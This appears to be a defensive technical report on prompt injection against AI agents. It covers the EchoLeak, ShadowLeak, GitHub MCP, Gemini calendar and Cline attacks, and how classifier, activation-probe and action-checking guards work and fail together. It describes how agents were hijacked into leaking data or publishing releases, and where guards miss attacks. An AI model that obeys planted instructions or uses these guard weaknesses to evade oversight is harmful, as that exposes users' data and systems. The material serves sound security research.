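EchoLeak sent its data through the employee's browser, where a company's security software might have recorded the request. ShadowLeak's request came from OpenAI's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the user's browser and the monitoring software on company computers might show no sign of it. Even a good guard on the company's own network can therefore miss the leak, because the data never crosses that network.

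Researchers reported the flaw to OpenAI in June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and confirmed this in September. There is no public evidence that anyone used it against real victims.

### GitHub and the limits of user approval

GitHub is a website where programmers store code in repositories, which can be public or private. It also publishes an MCP server, a program that lets an agent read and change those repositories. MCP (Model Context Protocol) is a common standard for connecting models to tools.

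*GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, showed how an attacker could use an agent's connection to GitHub to reach private data. The victim in the demonstration had one public and one private repository and used Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop assistant. The attacker filed an issue (a bug report or request) containing planted instructions in the public repository. When the agent read the issue, the instructions led it to collect private information and publish it in a pull request, a proposed code change that anyone could read.

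The agent used the victim's account, which had permission to read the private repository and write to the public one. It was a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler, and GitHub's server had no bug to fix. The user was the guard and could approve or refuse each action. But DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that Invariant's researchers suspected many people chose "always allow". An approval step works poorly if it interrupts people so often that they switch it off, and even an attentive user has to notice that one pull request among many contains something private.

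In August 2025, GitHub added a scan for passwords and other credentials in tool calls that involve public repositories. This blocks one of the most damaging kinds of leak, since a stolen credential gives an attacker further access. The scan would probably not have stopped Invariant's demonstration, which leaked personal information about the user. Software can recognise many credentials by their format, but it can't detect a sentence about someone's plans or salary this way.

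### A calendar invitation that started a video call

*Invitation Is All You Need* (2025) describes attacks on Google's Gemini assistant, which could read a user's calendar, open web addresses and control home devices. The researchers put instructions in a calendar invitation and sent it to the victim. The assistant read the instructions when the victim asked about upcoming events. In different versions of the attack, it then turned on the lights, opened a window or joined a video call that showed the victim to the attacker.

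The planted text could delay the action until the user next typed something ordinary, so that the user appeared to have triggered it. A guard that inspected only the latest message would have found nothing wrong. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) classifies the video-call attack as spyware and notes that asking about the calendar did not always trigger the attack.

The call also shows that an unauthorised action can itself be a leak. An action guard could have checked whether a question about tomorrow's meetings gave the assistant any reason to start a call.

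### The attack on Cline

Researchers carried out all the attacks above to expose a weakness, but the attack on Cline reached people who had not agreed to be tested on. Cline is an open-source coding assistant with more than five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its developers added an agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, to sort issues filed on GitHub. Anyone with an account could file an issue, and the issue's title went straight into the agent's prompt. The agent could also run shell commands, which let it use almost any program on the machine.

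The developers had tried to limit the damage the agent could do by running it on a temporary machine and giving it no permission to change Cline's code. But Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that the machine shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the automated process that published new versions every night. Someone who controlled the agent could tamper with those files, wait for the nightly process to use them and steal its publishing credentials. The permissions worked as configured, but the developers had overlooked the cache as a route to the publishing system.

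The security researcher Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, describes what happened next:

- **1 January 2026:** Khan reported the flaw privately. He followed up several times that month and again in February, but the developers did not act.
- **9 February:** Khan published his findings. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong one, so a credential for publishing the command-line version of Cline still worked.
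- **10 February:** Someone wrote to Khan anonymously, claiming to hold working credentials. He passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked them all.
- **17 February:** An attacker used the remaining credential to publish a new version, which also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' computers. Cline replaced it about eight hours later.

The attacker probably got in through an injection. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the nightly process between 31 January and 3 February, and considered the issue-sorting agent the most obvious route. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the attack to one issue, whose title the attacker had copied from Khan's public test repository. Khan had tried the attack on a copy of Cline's repository, where Claude followed the planted instructions every time. Cline confirmed the flaw, the exposed credential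 and the unauthorised release, but did not identify the attacker in its post-mortem.

About 4,000 people downloaded the release, according to a report cited in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). Some may not have installed it, so the number of affected computers may be lower than the title implies. Cline described OpenClaw as legitimate software, and found no malicious code in the release and no theft of user data. However, the attacker could have used the same credential to publish malware.

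Cline removed its issue-sorting agent, stopped using the shared cache when handling publishing credentials, and replaced long-lived credentials with a system that ties each release to a specific version of the code. These changes limit what an attacker can do with an agent that has followed an injection, but they don't make a model better at recognising one.

### The lethal trifecta

When Invariant published its GitHub demonstration, Willison called the combination behind it a "lethal trifecta". A few weeks later, he defined the term in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), warning against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The table shows where each element appeared.

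| Case | Untrusted content | Private data | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An email | Mail, files and chats | An image in Copilot's answer |
| ShadowLeak | An email | The Gmail inbox | A web address that the agent visited |
| GitHub demonstration | An issue in a public repository | A private repository | A public pull request |
| Gemini video call | A calendar invitation | Live video of the user | The call itself |
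| Cline | The title of an issue | Publishing credentials | Code planted in the nightly process |

The trifecta is a test for leaks, so it does not cover every unauthorised action. The attacker who opened someone's window needed no private data and no way to send anything out. OpenAI's source-and-sink pair covers such cases because the sink can be any dangerous ability. A developer who has removed one part of the trifecta still needs to check which tools could do harm without leaking anything.

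Willison listed 17 products in which researchers had found leaks of this kind since April 2023, including some from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and Slack. Vendors had fixed almost all of the leaks promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data left. This stops a known leak, but the agent may still follow planted instructions, and an attacker can look for another route. For example, *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack in which an email made Copilot gather data from the inbox and hide it in a link for the user to click. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, and Aim had a working version of EchoLeak the following January.

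Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to take data from a deployed AI system, which is hard to accept given the earlier Copilot flaw and Willison's list. Ravia makes the narrower, more plausible claim that earlier leaks either needed the user to point the chatbot at the malicious content or limited what an attacker could take.

Users can also create the trifecta themselves by connecting tools from several companies. One vendor's mail tool may bring in the attacker's text and another's browser may send the data out, and neither vendor controls the combination. Willison advises such users never to combine all three. He distrusts guards sold as catching 95% of attacks, since in web security "95% is very much a failing grade". EchoLeak supports his doubts about relying on a classifier. But applying his advice to the office assistant would make it much less useful.

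### How common are criminal attacks?

The best public evidence comes from scans of the web, which count attempts rather than successful attacks. In April 2026, Google reported on a search of Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. Google's researchers looked for phrases typical of injections, had Gemini judge the intent of each match and checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection.

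Many of the real injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business or requests for AI systems to stay away. A few tried to steal data or delete the reader's files, but these were mostly crude and looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google found little sign that attackers were using the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but without the underlying count, it's hard to tell whether that means many more pages or only a few.

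*Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives a more alarming account. It describes pages that tried to make agents send money, reveal sensitive information or destroy data. One page advertised "military glasses" at a fake discount and contained hidden text meant to persuade an AI reviewer to approve the advertisement. The researchers concluded that attackers were actively using indirect injection, but knew of no confirmed case in which such text had fooled a deployed ad checker. They rated severity by what the attacker wanted, so a "critical" rating doesn't mean anyone was harmed. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against these attacks, which is a reason to give the report's examples more weight than its conclusions.

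Researchers at another security company, Forcepoint, found the same injection templates on several websites. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, they took this as a sign of organised tools, though neither they nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection by August 2026.

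Some well-known incidents do not clearly count as prompt injection. In July 2026, researchers showed that a malicious browser extension could take over Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, and make it read the user's mail. The extension forged a mouse click that started one of the assistant's built-in tasks (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). It planted no text, so an input guard would have had nothing to detect. The attackers who stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance used fake job interviews and an internal AI tool, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn* (Cabral, 2026). This counts as prompt injection only if planted text steered the tool, and a thief with a stolen login could misuse it without any injection.

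The scans probably miss the attacks that matter most to a workplace agent. Common Crawl does not include private mail, calendars or company files, and Google's search for typical phrases could easily have missed text like the EchoLeak email, which read like a normal business message. Victims may not notice an attack either, since ShadowLeak could work without leaving a trace on their computers and EchoLeak looked like a broken image. The small number of confirmed criminal cases is therefore reasonable evidence against widespread obvious attacks, but much weaker evidence against a few careful ones.

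## What do classifier guards inspect, and how do they decide?

A classifier guard can inspect the text an agent is about to read, the model's internal activity while it reads, or the tool call it proposes afterwards. An attack on the office assistant can pass through all three points. Suppose the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, and the assistant calls its mail tool. One message from a stranger asks, in ordinary business prose, for the salary file to be sent to an outside accountant. If the assistant complies, its next tool call is an email to the accountant with the file attached.

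### AgentDojo, the test behind many of the figures

Many published error rates for these guards come from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has four simulated settings: an office with mail, a calendar and files; a Slack team-chat workspace; a travel agency; and a bank. Each contains invented data and working tools, so a payment changes the balance of a simulated account.

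The researchers wrote 97 user tasks, such as counting the day's appointments, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending a security code to an outside address. Pairing each user task with each attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases. The planted text goes where an outsider could plausibly have written it and where the agent will read it during the task.

Ordinary program code then checks the simulated data to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker's goal was met. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model for this check because a successful injection might hijack it too. The main measures are the share of user tasks completed without an attack, the share completed correctly under attack, and the attack success rate, which here means the share of test cases where the attacker's goal was met.

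AgentDojo has since grown to more than 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). *Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that AgentDojo and three similar benchmarks have flawed measures of success and bugs that stop agents from completing some tasks, so a difference of a point or two between guards means little. A bigger limitation is that most published scores are based on a few fixed attack templates, which a guard can learn to recognise.

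### Small text classifiers

The input guard that needs the least computing power is a small language model trained further on thousands of texts labelled as harmless or as attacks. Protect AI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard all build on versions of DeBERTa, a Microsoft model better suited to classifying text than to writing it. The classifier scores new text and flags it if the score passes a threshold. For the stranger's email, it would receive only the message, without the employee's request or the assistant's list of tools.

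Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes a detector trained on public datasets and on injections based on research papers and security competitions. The detector handles only English and does not cover jailbreaks. On 20,000 prompts from datasets not used in training, it caught 99.74% of injections, and 91.59% of the prompts it flagged were real injections. Combined with the reported accuracy of 95.25%, these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 9% of benign prompts.

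The detector did much worse on the text that agents read. Debenedetti and colleagues used it to check every tool result in AgentDojo and stopped the agent whenever it flagged one. It raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer tasks. In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) later found that it missed 22.0% of contaminated tool results on the same benchmark and flagged 28.4% of clean ones. If a harmless task needs five tool results and the errors are independent, a guard with that false-alarm rate will interrupt about four such tasks in five.

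Prompt Guard 2 has a narrower target. It labels a text malicious only if the text explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, according to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*. The first version had a separate label for any text that might make a model follow unintended instructions, but Meta dropped it as too broad to be useful. The guard is therefore not meant to catch the stranger's polite request for the salary file, and probably not a message like the EchoLeak email either.

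Within that narrower scope, Meta reports that the newer version missed 2.5% of a private collection of jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The first version missed 78.8% at the same false-alarm rate. Their AUCs were almost the same, 0.998 for the newer version and 0.987 for the first, so comparing AUCs would not show the large difference at a threshold an operator might use. Meta credits the improvement to a training method that penalises overconfident scores on harmless text.

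Prompt Guard 2 takes about 0.09 seconds to check 512 tokens, roughly a page, on a data-centre graphics processor. A smaller version takes 0.02 seconds but misses 11.3% of the jailbreaks. Developers have to split longer texts into segments, and each segment is another chance for a false alarm. A 60-page contract might make about 80 segments. If each segment had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the guard would flag that contract more than half the time even if it were harmless.

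Meta also compared the classifiers on AgentDojo, after setting each one's threshold so that it reduced the agents' completed tasks by 3%. Averaged over ten models, attacks succeeded in 17.6% of cases without a guard, 13.7% with Protect AI's detector and 3.3% with Prompt Guard 2, according to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. This comparison is fairer than one based on miss rates alone, because each guard reduces the agents' useful work by the same amount.

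Prompt Guard 2's performance still depends heavily on the attacks used to test it. In measurements from Mozilla.ai's documentation, *Prompt Guard*, it caught 97.3% of the attacks in the Gandalf collection, but its F1 score was only 0.24 on a collection from the company deepset. F1 combines misses and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1.

A guard with such gaps may still be worth running. Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, the model card for the first version, argues that less motivated attackers use common techniques that are easy to detect. It also recommends training the guard further on examples from the application it protects, since a request that is normal in one company's mail may be suspicious in another's.

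### Trigger words and false alarms

A classifier can do well on attacks by learning a shortcut. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) found that detectors associated words such as "ignore" with attacks, so they flagged a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning. To measure the problem, the paper introduced NotInject, a set of 339 harmless sentences that each contain one to three words common in injections. Four openly available detectors, including Protect AI's and the first Prompt Guard, labelled fewer than 60% of the sentences correctly, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

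Li and Liu then trained their own detector, InjecGuard, now called PIGuard. They started with 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections, mostly from 20 public datasets, and added examples in formats those datasets rarely covered, such as spreadsheets and log files. After a first round of training, they fed the detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token it flagged was one it had wrongly learned to treat as a sign of an attack. They had a language model write 1,000 harmless texts containing those tokens and added the texts to the training data. The detector's average accuracy across attacks, ordinary harmless text and NotInject was above 83%.

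Newer guards do better on this test. Mozilla.ai measured a false-alarm rate of 3.2% for Prompt Guard 2 on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports no false alarms for LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma, but a rate for Granite that rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three. A guard that never blocked anything would also raise no false alarms on NotInject, so a low false-alarm rate means little without a miss rate.

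A detector designed to avoid false alarms can still raise many of them in an agent. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested PIGuard with DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a recent model, on AgentDojo tasks. Without a guard, the fixed attacks succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases. PIGuard reduced this to zero, but it also cut the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 89.5% to 54.4%. For most users, that loss would outweigh the benefit of stopping attacks that the model mostly resisted anyway.

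### Asking a language model to remove the attack

PromptArmor uses an ordinary language model as its input guard, without further training. It prompts the model to decide whether a tool result contains an injection and, if so, to copy out the injected words. A program finds those words in the original text, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes them. The office assistant then receives the rest of the mail and can still summarise it, whereas a guard that stops the agent would leave the employee without a summary.

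Shi and colleagues tested several models in this role. They ran the agent on GPT-4.1 throughout and used four attack templates. The miss and false-alarm rates are shares of tool results. An attack counts as successful if any of the four templates achieved the attacker's goal.

| Input guard | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Attack success rate | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
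| None | – | – | 54.5% | 64% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 | 15.7% | 11.2% | 6.8% | 51% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4o | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 69% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 72% |
| PromptArmor with o4-mini | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 76% |
| Protect AI's detector | 22.0% | 28.4% | 18.9% | 30% |
| DataSentinel | 48.8% | 0.1% | 38.6% | 46% |

The capable models made far fewer errors than the small classifier. GPT-3.5, the weakest of them, missed 60% of the attacks until Shi and colleagues added a definition of prompt injection to its prompt. In the Qwen3 family, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), flagged 63% of clean tool results. When it could reason before answering, it missed 76% of the attacks instead. The version with 32 billion parameters made almost no errors of either kind.

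The researchers also checked whether GPT-4.1 had memorised AgentDojo by giving it the beginning of each text and comparing its continuation with the real one. Only 3.5% of the continuations closely matched, so memorisation probably does not explain the result. But the four templates are well known and fairly conspicuous. Shi and colleagues argue that a guard can also catch less conspicuous attacks by noticing that an instruction does not fit the user's task. That would help with the stranger's email, though their main test contains few messages as natural.

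The improvement requires an extra call to a large model for every tool result. Companies that cannot send private mail to an outside provider may want to run the guard on their own computers, which is easier with smaller models. *CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) tested three of these on the harmless sentences in NotInject and on 5,000 attack emails from LLMail-Inject, a public hacking competition. Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, caught 95.7% of the attacks but flagged 41.5% of the harmless sentences. Phi-4-mini flagged fewer than 1% of the harmless sentences but caught only 17.4% of the attacks.

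In CourtGuard, one model argues that a text is an attack, another argues that it is harmless, and a third gives the verdict. This usually reduced false alarms, but with two of the three models tested, it also missed many more attacks than a single judge. Wu and Maslowski note that such guards can take several seconds per check on a local machine, compared with about 0.02 seconds for a small classifier.

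DataSentinel, in the last row of the table, uses a model trained to be unusually easy to inject. The guard tells this model to repeat a secret key and then gives it the text to check. If the key is missing from the answer, something in the text has probably diverted the model. The method raised almost no false alarms on AgentDojo's tool results but missed nearly half of the attacks. It also works poorly on what users type, because ordinary requests are also instructions and can divert the model just as attacks do.

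### Reading the model's activations

As the office assistant's model processes the stranger's message, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Ye and colleagues trained probes on these activations to measure confusion about roles, and a guard can use such probes to look for signs of an attack that are hard to find in the message's wording.

Attention Tracker, the detector whose perfect benchmark AUC did not carry over to other attacks, uses a related signal, the share of the model's attention that goes to the developer's original instruction. Attention is the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. If the share falls below a threshold, the detector flags the input, on the assumption that another instruction has drawn the model's attention away.

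Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PVDetector*, look for a conflict with the agent's purpose instead. One of their test agents is a recipe assistant with orders to refuse anything unrelated to cooking. The method has four steps:

1. The developer collects 30 pairs of questions. One question in each pair is forbidden, such as why people should recycle, and the other is allowed, such as how to make a cake.
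2. The model processes all the questions, and a program records each layer's activations at the last token. For each layer, it subtracts the average for allowed questions from the average for forbidden ones. The result is a vector, *v*, that points from "allowed" towards "forbidden".
3. For a new input with activations *h*, the layer's score is (*h* · *v*) / |*v*|, which measures how far the activations extend in the forbidden direction.
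4. The program combines the scores from the layers that best separate the two kinds of question. It flags the input if the total exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set so that at most 1% of 100 harmless questions would exceed it.

The 30 pairs contain no attacks, so the detector does not depend on a collection of known injections. Wang and colleagues converted the vectors from one model's later layers into the words most closely associated with them, which included "sorry", "unable", "irrelevant" and "outside". Adding an attack to a forbidden question lowered its score, but the score usually stayed well above those of harmless questions. The model's activations could therefore still indicate that a question was forbidden even while the model was answering it.

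Across three models and five kinds of attack, PVDetector missed at most 0.3% of attacks and had false-alarm rates of 0.3% to 2.7%. Attention Tracker missed up to 5% on Llama 3.1 and up to 27% on the Qwen2.5 models. Two small classifiers, Prompt Guard 2 and Protect AI's detector, raised no false alarms, but each missed over 90% of attacks in some tests where the attacker pretended the original task was finished. PVDetector took 0.11 seconds per question, compared with 1.6 seconds for Attention Tracker and about 0.05 seconds for the two small classifiers.

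These figures do not transfer easily to the office assistant. All the attacks came from the user, who wanted something the agent's rules forbade. The office assistant is meant to search files and send mail, so the stranger's request might not register as a conflict. The closest test used a factory-monitoring agent that could read data but not change it. PVDetector missed no attacks there and had a false-alarm rate of 3.7%. But the forbidden request still came from the user, and the rule against it was in the system prompt.

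Vectors made for one agent may also work less well for another. With Llama 3.1, the recipe assistant's vectors missed 25% of one kind of attack on a trip planner. A company that rents a model through an API usually can't see its activations, so only the provider could run such a guard.

### Comparing an action with the user's goal

Suppose the stranger's message has passed every check so far, and the assistant proposes to email the salary file. An action guard can then check whether this email is relevant to summarising the morning's mail, without having to find the injection.

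Meta's LlamaFirewall combines Prompt Guard 2 with AlignmentCheck, which audits the agent's behaviour, and a scanner for insecure code (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025, *LlamaFirewall*). AlignmentCheck is a language model prompted with a few worked examples. It compares the full record of the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's stated goal and flags departures (Meta, *AlignmentCheck*). Meta's tests used Llama 4 Maverick, so each check required a call to a large model.

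Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* describes an attack on a travel-planning agent that reads a review site containing planted instructions. Prompt Guard 2 checks the page first and drops it if it detects the attack. If Prompt Guard 2 misses the attack, the agent may start summarising the user's chat history to send to the attacker. AlignmentCheck is meant to detect that this is unrelated to planning a holiday and stop the agent before it makes the request.

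On a private Meta dataset, AlignmentCheck missed 17% of attacks and had a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, according to *Cybersecurity for Agents*. Nobody outside Meta can check how varied those attacks were. Chennabasappa and colleagues called AlignmentCheck "still experimental", although LlamaFirewall as a whole was already in use at Meta. The miss rate is higher than the one Meta reports for Prompt Guard 2, but the two guards look for different things, and AlignmentCheck has the information it needs to flag a politely worded request for salary data.

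### What information each guard lacks

| Guard | What it receives | What it judges | What it may be unable to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small text classifier | The tool result | Whether the text resembles known attacks | Whether the sender is entitled to ask, and what the agent will do |
| PromptArmor | The tool result and the user's task | Whether the text contains an instruction that does not belong | Whether the agent would have followed the instruction |
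| PVDetector | The model's activations | Whether the input conflicts with the agent's purpose | Whether a request within that purpose is legitimate |
| AlignmentCheck | The user's goal and the record of reasoning and actions | Whether the actions serve the goal | Whether an attacker supplied the details of a plausible action |

An input guard that receives only the text cannot distinguish a finance director's request for the March figures from an identical message sent by a stranger. It also decides before the agent acts, so it may block an article about prompt injection that the agent would have summarised without harm.

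An action guard has the opposite difficulty. One of AgentDojo's banking tasks is to pay the bill in a named file. The amount and the recipient are supposed to come from that file, so if an attacker has changed the account number, the proposed payment still looks like the one the user asked for. When users leave more decisions to the agent, a guard that compares actions with the request has less to compare them with, and the agent is also easier to mislead. *AutoDojo* reports that on the banking tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no guard, an automated attacker succeeded in 66.7% of cases when the user left the action itself open, and in 13.9% when the user specified everything.

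Some injections never lead to a suspicious call. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a hotel listing with planted text that makes an agent recommend that hotel. The agent has searched for hotels and recommended one, as the user wanted, so an action guard may not flag anything.

### When the guard is itself a language model

As Greshake and colleagues warned, planted text may also steer a guard that is itself a language model, because the guard reads that text and its own instructions as one sequence of tokens. An attacker who suspects a guard is present can address part of the text to it, for instance by claiming someone has already approved the request.

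The danger is real, but a model can be better at detecting an attack than at resisting it. In Shi and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 fell for at least one of the four attack templates in 55% of cases when it ran the agent, but missed only 0.1% of the contaminated tool results when it was the guard. When it was the guard, its prompt was to look for injected instructions rather than to complete a task. However, the templates were written to steer an agent, so this result is weak evidence of how well the guard would detect text written to fool it, which is a harder test.

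Protect AI's detector produces only a score and was never trained to follow instructions, so instructing it to approve a message does not work. An attacker can still look for wording that scores below the threshold.

For an action guard, the risk depends on what the developer includes in its prompt. If AlignmentCheck receives the assistant's complete record, that record may include the stranger's message. Even without the message, the assistant's reasoning may include the stranger's excuse that the accountant needs the file today. A developer could give the guard only the employee's request and the proposed call, which removes most of the attacker's text, though some may remain in the body of the outgoing email. But without the bill, the guard couldn't check whether a payment matched it.

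## How much protection does a second or third guard add?

An office could put an input guard on incoming mail and an action guard on the assistant's tool calls. The action guard adds protection by catching attacks that the input guard misses, and its overall miss rate can be a poor predictor of how many of those it will catch. Auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also has two layers.

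### Combining miss rates

In a layered pipeline, each guard *i* gives an item *x* a score *s*ᵢ(*x*) and has its own threshold *t*ᵢ. The item passes only if *s*ᵢ(*x*) < *t*ᵢ for every guard, so any one guard can block it. The guards can read different text. In a single attack on the office assistant, for example, the input guard might score the stranger's email and the action guard might score the resulting tool call.

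For two guards, A and B, the share of attacks that passes both is:

P(A and B both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

The last term is B's miss rate on the attacks that A missed. If B's misses are unrelated to A's, this equals B's overall miss rate, and a developer can multiply the two guards' overall miss rates. Otherwise, multiplying them gives the wrong answer. A third guard adds another factor, its miss rate on the attacks that both A and B missed.

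Suppose A and B each miss 10% of attacks.

| How B's misses relate to A's | Attacks that pass both guards | Chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts passes |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1% | 63% |
| B misses half of what A misses | 5% | 99% |
| B misses exactly what A misses | 10% | Over 99.99% |

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give an equivalent formula that uses the correlation ρ between the two guards' misses. With miss rates *p* and *q*, the share of attacks that passes both is *pq* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)). For the two guards above, this is 1% + 9% × ρ, so a correlation of 0.44 raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 5%. A second guard that catches half of A's misses is still worth having, because it halves the number of attacks that get through, but one that misses exactly what A misses adds cost and false alarms without stopping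 any more attacks.

### Repeated attempts

Sending 100 emails costs an attacker almost nothing, but real attempts are rarely independent, as those in the table are assumed to be. A classifier normally gives the same text the same score, so 100 copies of one email count as a single attempt. An operator who notices dozens of blocked messages from one sender can also stop the attack before all 100 attempts are made.

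An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the table suggests. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) found in *STACK* that layered guards against misuse stopped standard attacks but failed against an attack designed for layered guards. They noted that their results are also relevant to pipelines that protect agents from prompt injection.

An attack that gets past the guards can still fail, because the agent may ignore the planted instruction. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) studied two widely used injection detectors and found no sign that the attacks they missed were weaker than those they caught. Of the missed attacks, 39% to 44% worked on the target models, compared with 37% to 46% of the caught ones. If 40% of missed attacks work and the guards together miss 1% of attacks, an attacker has a 33% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. A more resistant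 model would lower that chance, unless the few attacks that still work on it are mostly the ones the guards miss.

### Do real guards miss the same attacks?

Language models that judge an agent's actions tend to miss the same harmful ones. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, collected 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which a guard should block, such as deleting a production database. The guards were several language models, which each judged the action's text, and a set of 174 rules that matched dangerous patterns in the text. The last column of the table shows the combined miss rate predicted by multiplying the guards' separate miss rates.

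| Guards | Dangerous actions that all of them missed | Share of the 560 | Prediction if misses were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 59 | 10.5% | – |
| Claude Opus and Claude Haiku | 29 | 5.2% | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus, Haiku and Sonnet | 26 | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus and the rules | 7 | 1.3% | 1.4% |

Haiku also missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions when tested alone, and it missed about half of the 59 that Opus missed. Sonnet, added as a third judge, caught only three more. The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, more than Opus or Haiku, but they caught 52 of the 59 that Opus missed.

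Choosing models from different companies helped little. When Yang added a judge from DeepSeek, its misses coincided with the other judges' misses about as strongly as the Claude models' misses did with one another's.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests two reasons why guards fail together. An input that fools one model is likely to fool another from the same family, and two guards that cannot process transliterated Telugu will both miss an attack written in it. Guards may also fail together because some attacks are hard for any guard to recognise. Yang estimated that this difficulty accounts for 32% to 62% of the judges' excess shared misses, depending on the method, and could not determine what causes the rest.

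Improving one guard may therefore not improve the pipeline as a whole. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule set's miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%, but they caught no additional actions that had got past any group of three judges. A developer who compared only the guards' separate miss rates would have seen an improvement.

The encouraging result for Opus and the rules has limits. Yang detected no correlation between the rules and the judges, but that does not show they are independent. The rules missed 52.9% of actions involving cloud services and identity management, which the original rules did not target. On a harder collection from another research team, the misses of rules and judges overlapped substantially. Nobody in these tests was trying to evade the guards, and an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

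### How false alarms add up

A harmless item gets through only if no guard flags it, so each new guard can add false alarms. Suppose two guards check every tool result, each with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and the agent reads 50 results during a task. If the 100 checks are independent, at least one false alarm occurs in 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, of tasks. With one guard, the figure is 39%. It stays at 39% if both guards flag exactly the same harmless items, so it is better for false alarms to overlap, unlike misses, which let more attacks through when they overlap.

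In practice, false alarms cluster on particular inputs. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran the correct tool calls for each AgentDojo task with no attack present and gave the results to 15 detectors. PIGuard gave the highest possible score, 1.00, to a tool's short message confirming a password change. An agent with that guard would fail every time a user changed a password this way, however rare false alarms were elsewhere.

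Two detectors with almost the same false-alarm rate can interrupt different numbers of tasks. Protect AI's detector flagged 30.1% of harmless tool results and would have stopped 69.1% of tasks. PIGuard flagged 29.5%, but its false alarms were concentrated in fewer tasks, so it would have stopped 59.8%. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.6% and would have stopped 2.1%. For choosing a guard, the share of interrupted tasks is more useful than the share of flagged items. Developers can measure it on their own agent's tool results without any attack examples.

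### When attacks are rare, most alarms are false

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, use a standard formula for the share of alarms that are real:

Share of real alarms = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

Here π is the share of items that are attacks, *d* is the share of attacks that the guard detects and *f* is its false-alarm rate. Suppose attacks are ten times rarer than in the earlier office mail example, at one item in 10,000, and the guard still detects 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Among a million items, it flags 90 of the 100 attacks and 9,999 harmless items, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real.

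Published tests rarely resemble this. In the 11 evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test items. Their own tests used records of agents' tool calls. If 2% of the records contained an attack, a detector with an AUC of 0.879 would raise about 12 false alarms for every real one. AlignmentCheck, running on an open model, would do little better, with fewer than 10% of its alarms real. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) shows that a detector that reads prompts also has a smaller share of real alarms when attacks are rarer. With nine harmless prompts for every attack, 89.3% of its alarms would be real, but with 999, only 7.0% would be.

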